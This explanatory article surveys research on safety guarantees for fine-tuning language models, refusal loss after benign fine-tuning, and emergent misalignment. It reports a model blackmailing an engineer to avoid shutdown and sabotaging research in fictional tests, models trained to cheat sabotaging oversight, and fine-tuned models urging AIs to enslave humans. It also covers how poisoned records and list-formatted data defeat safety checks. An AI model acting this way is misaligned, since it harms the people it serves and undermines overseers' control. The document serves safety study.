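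Customers whose models fail will also want to try again. If the hospital submits 20 unsafe models in a row, each with a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of questions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A seller that allows unlimited attempts at the stated δ therefore offers a weaker guarantee than it appears to. In the insulin experiment, the researchers tested several candidates on the same data and corrected for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. For 20 attempts, the hospital's δ of 0.05 would become 0.0025 per attempt. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 questions would then be 5.5 points, so no model could pass.

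### Applying the test to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to RLHF with a method called HC-RLHF.

Ordinary RLHF usually has one reward model, so a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful. HC-RLHF, like the earlier method Safe RLHF, scores helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Raters pick the more helpful of two answers and, separately, the more harmful one. The helpfulness labels train a reward model r(x, y), and the harmfulness labels train a cost model C(x, y), which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Training then aims to maximize the model's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold τ.

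Safe RLHF provides no guarantee that the finished model meets this limit. HC-RLHF adds a safety test at the end, and it makes the limit stricter during training so that the model is more likely to pass:

mean(C) + K(δ) · sd(C) ≤ τ.

Here sd(C) is the standard deviation of the cost scores, and K(δ) is larger when δ is small or when there are few samples. This pessimistic constraint has to be stricter than an ordinary confidence bound because training compares a long series of slightly different models on the same prompts, and some will look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues set K to four times the usual t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the final test. The choice of K affects how often the procedure returns a model, but the guarantee holds whatever K is.

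In the test, the candidate answers prompts not used in its training, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound on the average cost. The theorem is that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose average cost is above τ is at most δ. The proof reuses the Seldonian argument. It needs test scores that are independent and correct on average, which holds when the prompts are a random sample and the candidate is fixed before the test. It also assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which makes the method quasi-Seldonian in the terms of the 2019 paper. A version with Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption but needs cost scores with a known range.

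Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee with 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion weights, setting δ to 0.1 and resampling 1,000 training prompts each time. No trial returned an unsafe model. This is weak evidence, because 30 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the promised 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the reason to think the test would stop an unsafe model is the proof, not this experiment.

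They also trained a model with three billion weights once at each of five thresholds, setting aside 4,000 prompts for the test. Safe RLHF exceeded the limit at the two strictest thresholds, and HC-RLHF met all five. Those results rely on the same cost model that guided the training, so a comparison by a different judge is more informative. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

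### What the customer's data still decide

In the HC-RLHF theorem, "unsafe" means a high average score from the cost model. A hospital that used an RLHF toolkit would train the cost model on its own raters' labels. If the raters did not know that a certain dose is dangerous for patients with kidney disease, the cost model would learn to score that dose as harmless. An assistant that recommended the dose to those patients could pass the test at any δ.

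A cost model can also misjudge answers even when the raters judged correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the cost model rated the harmless answer, to call a locksmith or wait, as unsafe. It also rated as unsafe a refusal that described social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) as "dangerous and unethical".

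Pandit and colleagues trace some of the errors to the use of comparisons. When raters compare two harmless answers, they must still mark one as more harmful. Safe RLHF also collects a label marking each answer as safe or unsafe, but five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons and only five labels. They constructed an example with five answers in which the comparisons outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range.

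HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the raters' choices equally well. The comparisons therefore cannot determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Safe RLHF has extra terms in its training formula that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but HC-RLHF omits them. A customer who used HC-RLHF with τ = 0 would need to read a sample of answers to find out what level of harm a score of zero represented.

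Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which fixes the zero point. The cost model agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. A grader that is wrong on about 8% of answers cannot on its own establish that a model gives harmful answers less than 5% of the time. They also label any answer that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Under that rule, the toxicology laboratory's model could fail for giving the fatal dose of paracetamol.

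The word "certifiable" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about training with a fixed penalty for cost above the limit. If the penalty is large enough, the model that is optimal under the penalized objective exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount ε. But nobody can confirm that training a large model has found the optimum, and in practice the paper uses a moderate penalty without calculating how large the theorem needs it to be. A seller could check the finished model with a held-out test, which does not depend on how well the training worked.

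An average can hide harmful answers even when every score is right. Suppose 900 answers have a harm score of −2 and 100 have a harm score of +10. The average is −0.8, so the model counts as safe under a threshold of zero, although one answer in ten is clearly harmful. The hospital can avoid this by scoring each answer 0 or 1 and limiting the share of 1s, as in the dosing example, but then it has to decide how bad an answer must be to score 1.

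The test prompts matter as much as the labels. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice on 30% of questions about children and 0.5% of other questions, and 1% of the test questions are about children. Its overall rate would be about 0.8%, so it would probably pass a 1,000-question test with the 5% limit. If the hospital then opened the assistant to its children's ward and the share of questions about children rose to 20%, the rate would rise to 6.4%, which is above the limit, even though the model had not changed and the seller's calculation had been correct.

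Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. They mention that harmful requests may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection. A seller cannot test a model on future prompts, but it can say which population the test prompts came from and how long the result should be considered valid.

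### When one bad record is enough

Some Seldonian guarantees can also fail if just a few records are false. Ozisik and Thomas showed this in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) for algorithms that use old records to decide whether to adopt a new policy (a rule for choosing actions). In the insulin case, the algorithm has data on patients who used the old formula and must predict how they would have done with a new one.

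The usual technique is importance weighting. Each record gets a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the new policy would choose a certain dose 50% of the time and the old one chose it 1% of the time, a record with that dose counts 50 times. The ratios multiply over a series of decisions, so ten decisions with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024. The method is correct on average when the records are true, but a false record with a large weight can count as much as hundreds of true ones.

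Ozisik and Thomas considered an attacker who knows the test and adds false records, each combining the largest possible weight with a perfect outcome. They tried this on a small navigation puzzle and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the old one. The worse policy passed the test after the attacker added 49 false records under ordinary importance weighting, but only one under a common variant that divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. The variant does not strictly satisfy the guarantee even on clean data, but Ozisik and Thomas included it because it needs less data and people are more likely to use it.

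An attacker is the worst case, but errors can do similar damage. The paper notes that 49 records could be a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump.

They also designed a more robust algorithm, Panacea, which caps every weight. The user specifies k, the number of records that could be false, and α, the most that false records may raise the estimate. Panacea calculates the cap from these two numbers. On the diabetes simulator, with a strict α of 0.01, it took 65 false records to defeat the variant that one had defeated previously. With α = 1, one was enough again.

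Panacea's weakness is that somebody has to know k. The guarantee fails if the true number of false records exceeds k, but setting k too high lowers the cap so far that the algorithm mostly keeps the old policy. The paper suggests using known error rates from the systems that prepared the data. A hospital might have such a rate for typing errors, but it would have more trouble estimating how many records a dishonest employee had changed.

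The hospital's test of its assistant is much less fragile than this, because the new model answers the test questions itself and every answer counts once. One false score among 1,000 changes the observed rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the hospital knew that at most 5 of the 1,000 scores were wrong, the seller could allow for them by passing only models with at most 6 dangerous answers instead of 11. But false scores in a real test may be numerous or clustered. A pharmacist who misreads the guideline for one drug could misjudge every answer about it. False records among the training examples are a separate problem, since they can change the model without altering the test.

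### Limiting the new model instead of rejecting it

"No Solution Found" is an expensive answer for a customer who has paid for training. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, propose returning a cautious mixture of the old model and the new one instead. They begin with a model M whose rate of harm is already acceptable and a new model that does its job better but may be unsafe. The mixture gives each answer the probability

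p_β(y | x) ∝ min(p_new(y | x), β · p_M(y | x)).

β limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under M. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose M recommends 5 mg of a drug with probability 0.9, 2.5 mg with probability 0.099 and 50 mg with probability 0.001. After fine-tuning on flawed notes, the new model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 2, the mixture's are 0.5, 0.495 and 0.005. If the hospital's new protocol is 2.5 mg, the mixture has learned most of it and gives the dangerous 50 mg dose very little probability. But the cap works only because M already gave 2.5 mg a fairly high probability. If that probability had also been 0.001, the cap would have limited 2.5 mg as strongly as 50 mg.

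To choose β, the method uses answers from M that somebody has already checked for harm. It reweights them to estimate how much harm the mixture would do. It then raises β step by step, stopping before the estimate plus an allowance for one unseen worst case would exceed the customer's limit α. These are importance weights again, but the cap on the mixture also keeps them from growing very large.

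Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most α plus a small term that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. They assume nothing about how the new model was trained, only that it and M can produce the same answers. So a seller could use the method on a model without ever having seen the file it was trained on, provided the seller could trust M and the checked answers.

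The guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits the average rate of harm over all the datasets that customers might have brought, not the chance that a particular customer gets an unsafe model. If 100 hospitals set α at 5%, 20 of them could have models that do harm 15% of the time, as long as the other 80 averaged 2.5%. Within a single hospital, the limit applies to the average across questions, not to each patient, and it holds only if the kinds of questions stay the same.

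The evidence so far comes from tasks that differ from a hospital assistant's work. In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without the method, the share of proposals that broke the task's rules rose above 80%. The method kept that share near the level the researchers chose, and a moderate limit slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. The researchers also tested medical answers, but with a related technique that removes doubtful claims from finished answers. It kept the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below each target. The theorem for the mixture also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

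### Staying safe during training

A test at the end of training doesn't check earlier versions of the model, which matters if real users rate the answers during RLHF or if the customer deploys an early checkpoint. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, SafeX-RLHF. Every model that the procedure runs during training must meet the safety limits, including the slightly altered copies it tries to find the direction of improvement.

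The method estimates the distance between the current model and each limit, using raters' judgements of whether individual answers are acceptable. It deliberately underestimates this distance to allow for errors in those judgements. The training formula includes the logarithm of the distance, which falls steeply as the distance approaches zero and so pushes the model away from the limit. The method also keeps each step short enough that the model covers at most half of the remaining distance. As a result, with high probability, the model never crosses a limit during training. As with HC-RLHF, the limits apply to a model's average behaviour, so a model that meets them can still give some harmful answers.

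The proof requires a starting model that is already safe by some margin, and raters whose answers follow a known statistical pattern. The seller might be able to supply the starting model, but the customer usually provides the raters.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, and compared it with an earlier method that guarantees safety only on average over the run. They estimated that 43.5% of the models the earlier method produced during its run exceeded the safety limit, while none of the new method's did. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the earlier one reached 2.94.

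The main obstacle to selling such a guarantee is the number of judgements it requires. The researchers froze the original weights, trained only eight new ones, and used simulated raters in place of people. Even so, their settings imply that a single run of 300 steps needs about 79 million judgements of whether an answer is acceptable. One term in their formula for the number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of trained weights, so training 80 weights instead of eight would multiply that term by 100,000.

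## How the same procedure gives different results on different data

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, refuses when asked how to rob a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two copies of it with the same settings. One copy trained on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and the other on 1,600 school maths problems. Nothing in either dataset suggested that robbing banks is acceptable. After training, the Alpaca copy answered the bank question with a plan, while the maths copy still refused.

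This is data dependence: A and M stay fixed, D changes, and the safety of the result changes with it. In symbols, there are two files D₁ and D₂ for which

g(A(M, D₁)) ≤ 0 < g(A(M, D₂)).

Chance can also produce a gap between two runs, so a fair comparison repeats each run with different random seeds.

The files in this section contain no harmful content, and nobody wrote them to do damage. A customer could read every line and find nothing to remove. These files are unlike a file full of doubled doses, which unsurprisingly produces a bad model. Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples has much wider effects, is a separate problem.

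### Ordinary instructions weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first clear demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, with one pass through each dataset. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and Dolly, a similar set, about 15,000. LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions and answers about images. Before and after training, the researchers sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose in every case:

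| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

Llama-2 generally lost more of its safety when Qi and colleagues trained it with larger steps and fewer examples per step, so a careless customer could do more damage than the table shows. But a customer who followed the instructions would still have weakened the model, because the figures in the table come from Meta's recommended settings and from an API that let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. The damage was also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning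 consistently among the weaker categories, so a test that left them out would have understated the loss.

### Which harmless data do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. Suppose z is a harmless example and z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer. One training step of size η on z moves the weights from θ to θ′, and the model's error ℓ on z′ falls by roughly

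ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩.

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how the error changes as each weight moves. The angle brackets mean multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, learning the harmless example also makes the model slightly better at giving the harmful answer. He et al. scored every example by how closely its gradient matched the average for ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched the average for refusals of the same requests. They also tried a simpler score, which compares the model's internal state at the end of each answer.

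They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on separate sets of 100 examples. The original model complied with none of 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it complied with 13%. After training on 100 examples with high scores on the simpler measure, it complied with 71%, compared with 66% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The 100 examples with the lowest gradient scores raised compliance to only 4%.

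Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or maths problems, so the researchers tested the list format by rewriting the answers in the 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. Compliance after training rose from 13% to 55.5%. The rewriting hardly changed the information in the answers, and it added nothing harmful for a content screen to catch.

The developer's own safety data matter as well. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained versions of Llama-2 so that they knew which safety examples had been used for each. They suspected that fine-tuning would weaken a model's refusals more if its safety examples resembled the customer's task. In one comparison, they trained two 13-billion-weight models on 5,000 safety examples each, then on 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.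 The model whose safety data resembled the task then gave unsafe answers to 80% of harmful requests, compared with 70% for the other.

Part of that gap existed before training on the customer's data, when the two kinds of model averaged 17% and 10%. For the smaller model, the gap after training on Alpaca was 5 points. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection even did worse than the similar one. Similarity therefore seems to have a modest effect. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much. With all 7,700 safety examples, the smaller model ended at 32% after Alpaca, compared with 40% to 45% for the versions with 5,000. Customers usually cannot see what safety data went into M, and neither can sellers of other companies' models.

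### Measurements from 2026

Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison in November 2026. They put themselves in the position of a provider fine-tuning a safe model on a customer's harmless data, and trained 138 models from eight originals with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used LoRA. Three of the datasets were general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two were narrow tasks: GSM8K, the school maths problems, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For four of the models, the two kinds of data gave completely separate results. The figures are the share of 288 harmful requests with which each model complied, with the range over its LoRA runs:

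| Original model | Before | After general instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Qwen3-32B is among the models that Microsoft offers for fine-tuning, so the last row is close to a product on sale.

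The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. Maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, and fewer than half of the Gemma-3-12B runs on general instructions raised it by 10 points or more. Three runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

The findings on maths disagree with earlier ones. He et al. found that training on 100 random GSM8K problems brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 41% compliance, but in the later tests 1,600 such problems barely affected most of the newer models. The training settings also differed, so it is hard to tell whether they or the models explain the change.

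A ranking of examples by risk may not carry over to other models either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise a model's rate of unsafe answers from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as those that conflicted most, or as random ones. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found a large difference between the top and bottom of their ranking. Guo and colleagues did their main analysis on a model they had safety-trained themselves, whose refusals may have been easier to break than those of a commercial model. Still, a seller that wants to accept or reject files by such a ranking would have to validate it again for every base model it offers.

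*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that take audio as input.

### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues named forgetting as a possible cause. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many things, so it could erase what the model learned in safety training about which requests are harmful. They also suggested that training a model to be more helpful might make it less likely to refuse, even if it forgets nothing.

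Cao and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation with a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal numbers at one point in the text to estimate whether the request is harmful. They fitted the probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. If training had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the probe would have stopped working. At the last word of the request, it still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

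The probe did worse a few steps later, just before the answer begins, where it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The distance it measures between harmful and harmless requests shrank by 62% in those models but by only 13% in the models that kept their refusals. Some change at this point is normal, because every training example teaches the model how to begin an answer. A second probe, for the length of the request, also got weaker there, but its losses in the two groups were much closer, at 42% and 28%.

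These results are evidence against the model having forgotten what harm is, though a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other evidence. In their experiments, a few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with refusal-style words cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any training. Neither method should work so easily if the model had to relearn what harm is.

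A better explanation may be that safety training mostly affects how an answer starts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits this account to 2025 work by Qi and others. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If safety training mainly changed the first few factors, it would leave the later ones roughly as they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts its reply to the bank question with a refusal 99% of the time and gives a usable plan in 95% of its other replies. It then gives a plan about 1% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the 99% to 50% and changes nothing else, the model gives a plan about 48% of the time.

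Training on helpful answers could easily have that effect, because none of them begins with "I'm sorry". For their list examples, He and colleagues suggested that training might teach a model to open with "1." instead, which fits the jump they saw after rewriting answers as lists. This explanation also fits the location of the change that Cao and colleagues measured, but it does not explain why maths and medical questions, which contain no refusals either, left most of the models in the 2026 comparison intact.

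### When the data are meant to teach good behaviour

The examples matter just as much when their purpose is alignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 model. In fictional tests, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training data consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

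The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and showed the assistant behaving well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the same kind of scenario, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But the improvement was mostly confined to tests that resembled the training data. Separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour, did not show the same gain.

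A dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text did better. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. The assistant never faces the dilemma itself and uses no tools. The model trained on this dataset matched the best result on the original tests and did best overall on the separate audit.

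In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to existing chat exercises also helped, though the model never needed the tools.

In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, even though the unrevised answers were not harmful. This comparison isolates the effect of the examples particularly well because the topics and the training method were the same.

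Anthropic tested its own models, mostly older and smaller ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out bad behaviour in situations their tests miss. Their success is also not typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

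### Is alignment in the algorithm or in the examples?

The advice experiment suggests that the difference in results comes mostly from the examples. Supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in a file more probable, and it did this equally well with the revised and unrevised answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* when they repaired models that had lost their safety training. With the same methods, one public safety dataset restored more safety than another. They attribute this to the first dataset's wider range of topics and larger size, so their comparison does not separate quality from quantity.

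The algorithm still matters. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three sets of general instructions, the model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests. When they trained all the weights on the same sets, it complied with 53% to 84%. A seller could therefore truthfully say that one procedure tends to do less damage than another, but could not tell the customer how much damage to expect, because that also depends on M and D.

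A seller might answer that the method for producing good examples is itself a procedure. Anthropic's method is to draft a dilemma, improve it, draft an answer, and then revise the answer against a written set of principles. A company could sell that as software, and a hospital could replace Claude's constitution with its own principles. This would be more valuable than a training algorithm alone. But the result would depend on how good the hospital's principles were and how well the revising model applied them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently on other developers' models, so the seller would have to test the result for each new customer.

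### What the hospital should expect

Fine-tuning on MedQA, the closest of these datasets to the hospital's own, did not change refusal rates by more than a few points in any model that Cao and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning does not always break safety, since 54 of their 138 runs overall raised harmful compliance by less than 10 points.

Unlike a set of exam questions, the hospital's file pairs descriptions of patients with a doctor's advice, often written as a numbered list: stop one drug, start another, repeat the blood test on Friday. That may make it more like the general instructions that did the damage. Summarising conversations is also a narrow task, and training on it did serious damage in experiments by Hsiung and colleagues. The hospital could run its own small trial, training one copy of the model on notes in list form and another on the same notes in plain sentences, with several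 seeds for each.

All the figures on harmless task data concern requests that a model ought to refuse, so they don't show whether its doses are right.

The Claude experiments bear on dosing only by analogy. If the hospital trained the assistant on questions written to look like its pharmacists' test, the assistant might pass that test and do no better on the wards. The assistant might learn more from notes that explain why a patient with kidney disease needs a lower dose than from notes that give only the dose. These are guesses, since Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical behaviour, not medicine.

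How much the loss of refusals matters depends on who uses the model. Qi and colleagues took their test requests from lists of prohibited uses, and Cao and colleagues took theirs from two standard collections of harmful requests. Few doctors will send a hospital assistant requests like these. Suppose that doctors send 500,000 requests a year, that one in 10,000 is harmful, and that fine-tuning raises compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 40%. The assistant would go from one harmful answer every two years to 20 a year. If the hospital then put the same model on its public website, and one request in 100 was harmful, it would give 2,000 harmful answers a year at the same volume.

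## Training data whose effects cannot be read off the examples

A model with emergent misalignment gives malicious answers even to ordinary questions, whereas a model that has lost its refusals does harm only when someone asks for something harmful. *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., 2026) described the effect in *Nature*, about a year after the preprint. The training examples were code with security holes and contained nothing hostile.

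### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pairs of requests and replies. In each pair, a user who appears to be a beginner asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers had deleted the comments, checked the variable names and searched for security-related words so that nothing in the code would give the hole away.

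Afterwards they asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AI. One reply was that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them (quoted by Evans, a member of the team, in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*). Other answers praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

GPT-4o gave such answers only some of the time, and less often on 48 other questions the researchers had chosen in advance. A referee for *Nature* objected that the other models gave misaligned answers to those 48 questions at most about 3% of the time. Betley and colleagues cited in reply later work on GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on the insecure code. They also argued that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

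The fine-tuned GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests and behaved quite differently from a comparison model that the researchers had trained to accept them. A seller that tested only for refusals could therefore approve a model that expresses admiration for the Nazis.

### The same code, requested for a reason

Training on secure code caused no misalignment, so the security holes mattered, but they were not enough on their own. In another version of the file, the researchers kept the insecure code and had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. After training on this version, the model gave almost no misaligned answers.

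Evans suggests that a well-behaved assistant would rarely write insecure code unasked, while a malicious one often would, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. Treat the model as uncertain whether it is playing a malicious assistant (E) or a helpful one (H). Training on an answer y to a request x then changes the odds:

new odds of E = old odds of E × p(y | x, E) / p(y | x, H).

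Suppose a malicious assistant would give beginners code with an undisclosed security flaw 80% of the time, and a helpful one 2% of the time (the numbers are invented). Each training example with such a flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 40. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants would supply it, so the example barely changes the odds. Training does not literally follow Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows how the same code could have different effects depending on the request.

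One of the referees doubted that the model infers anything about motives. On this view, the mention of a class may simply be a strong harmless cue that outweighs the rest of the example. The experiment cannot settle which account is right, but both make the effect of an answer depend on the request that came before it. A seller's screen that reads only the answers would have to give both files the same verdict, and it would be wrong about one of them. (Researchers have since turned the control into a protective method called inoculation prompting.)

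Context also includes format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code that returns the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as programming advice with the same vulnerability. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

### Bad advice in eight fields

Few customers would train a model on insecure code, but many have files of advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested training data in health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 questions, using a stricter definition of misalignment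 than Betley and colleagues had.

Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because obvious errors led to more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent. Still, the hospital cannot assume that errors a pharmacist would miss are harmless.

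The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. The model wrote all the answers itself and received only scores, but it became misaligned too. A customer could cause this by writing a faulty grader, without supplying any bad examples.

The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. In mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. The hospital would surely notice if a quarter of its 20,000 notes, or 5,000, were wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that smaller shares are not necessarily safe, since deliberate poisoning can work with far less bad data.

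They also analysed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, each of which responds to some kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment on the 44 questions. A seller with access to the model's internals could use this feature as an early warning.

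Retraining the misaligned insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment on the 44 questions back to almost zero, and retraining it on correct health advice did nearly as well. But some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal by the end of the retraining, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

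*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on quick repair. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. A seller that offers brief training on good examples as a remedy should therefore retest the model after any later training.

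Wang and colleagues' negative results are more reassuring for the hospital. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors: vulnerable code from public repositories, wrong answers to maths questions, and a general set of flawed questions and answers. As long as the models remained coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. Models trained longer gave some nasty answers but also rambled, and good human-written data had almost the same effect as bad. The toxic persona feature was barely active. Typing errors in doctors' notes are more like these data than like 6,000 answers that a model wrote to be wrong, so emergent misalignment is probably not the hospital's main worry.

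Training on cheating also gave a mixed result. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the 44 questions in the main test. But they were more likely to sabotage oversight or to state answers they had no means of finding, and the main test does not detect either behavior.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice usually becomes harmful in general, although becoming harmful only on medical questions would also fit the data. Experts in a survey failed to predict this. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two outcomes directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the general harm, and they had to add a KL penalty like the one in RLHF to limit the harm to medical questions.

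They found that the broad solution fits the training data better, is more efficient, and holds up better under small disturbances to the model. It also changes the model's behavior more on the kind of text the model first learned from. This is plausible because plenty of that text comes from people who are reckless or cruel about everything, and very little comes from people who are cruel about medicine but kind about everything else. As Evans points out, a training file containing only bad examples also gives the model no reason to stay well behaved elsewhere.

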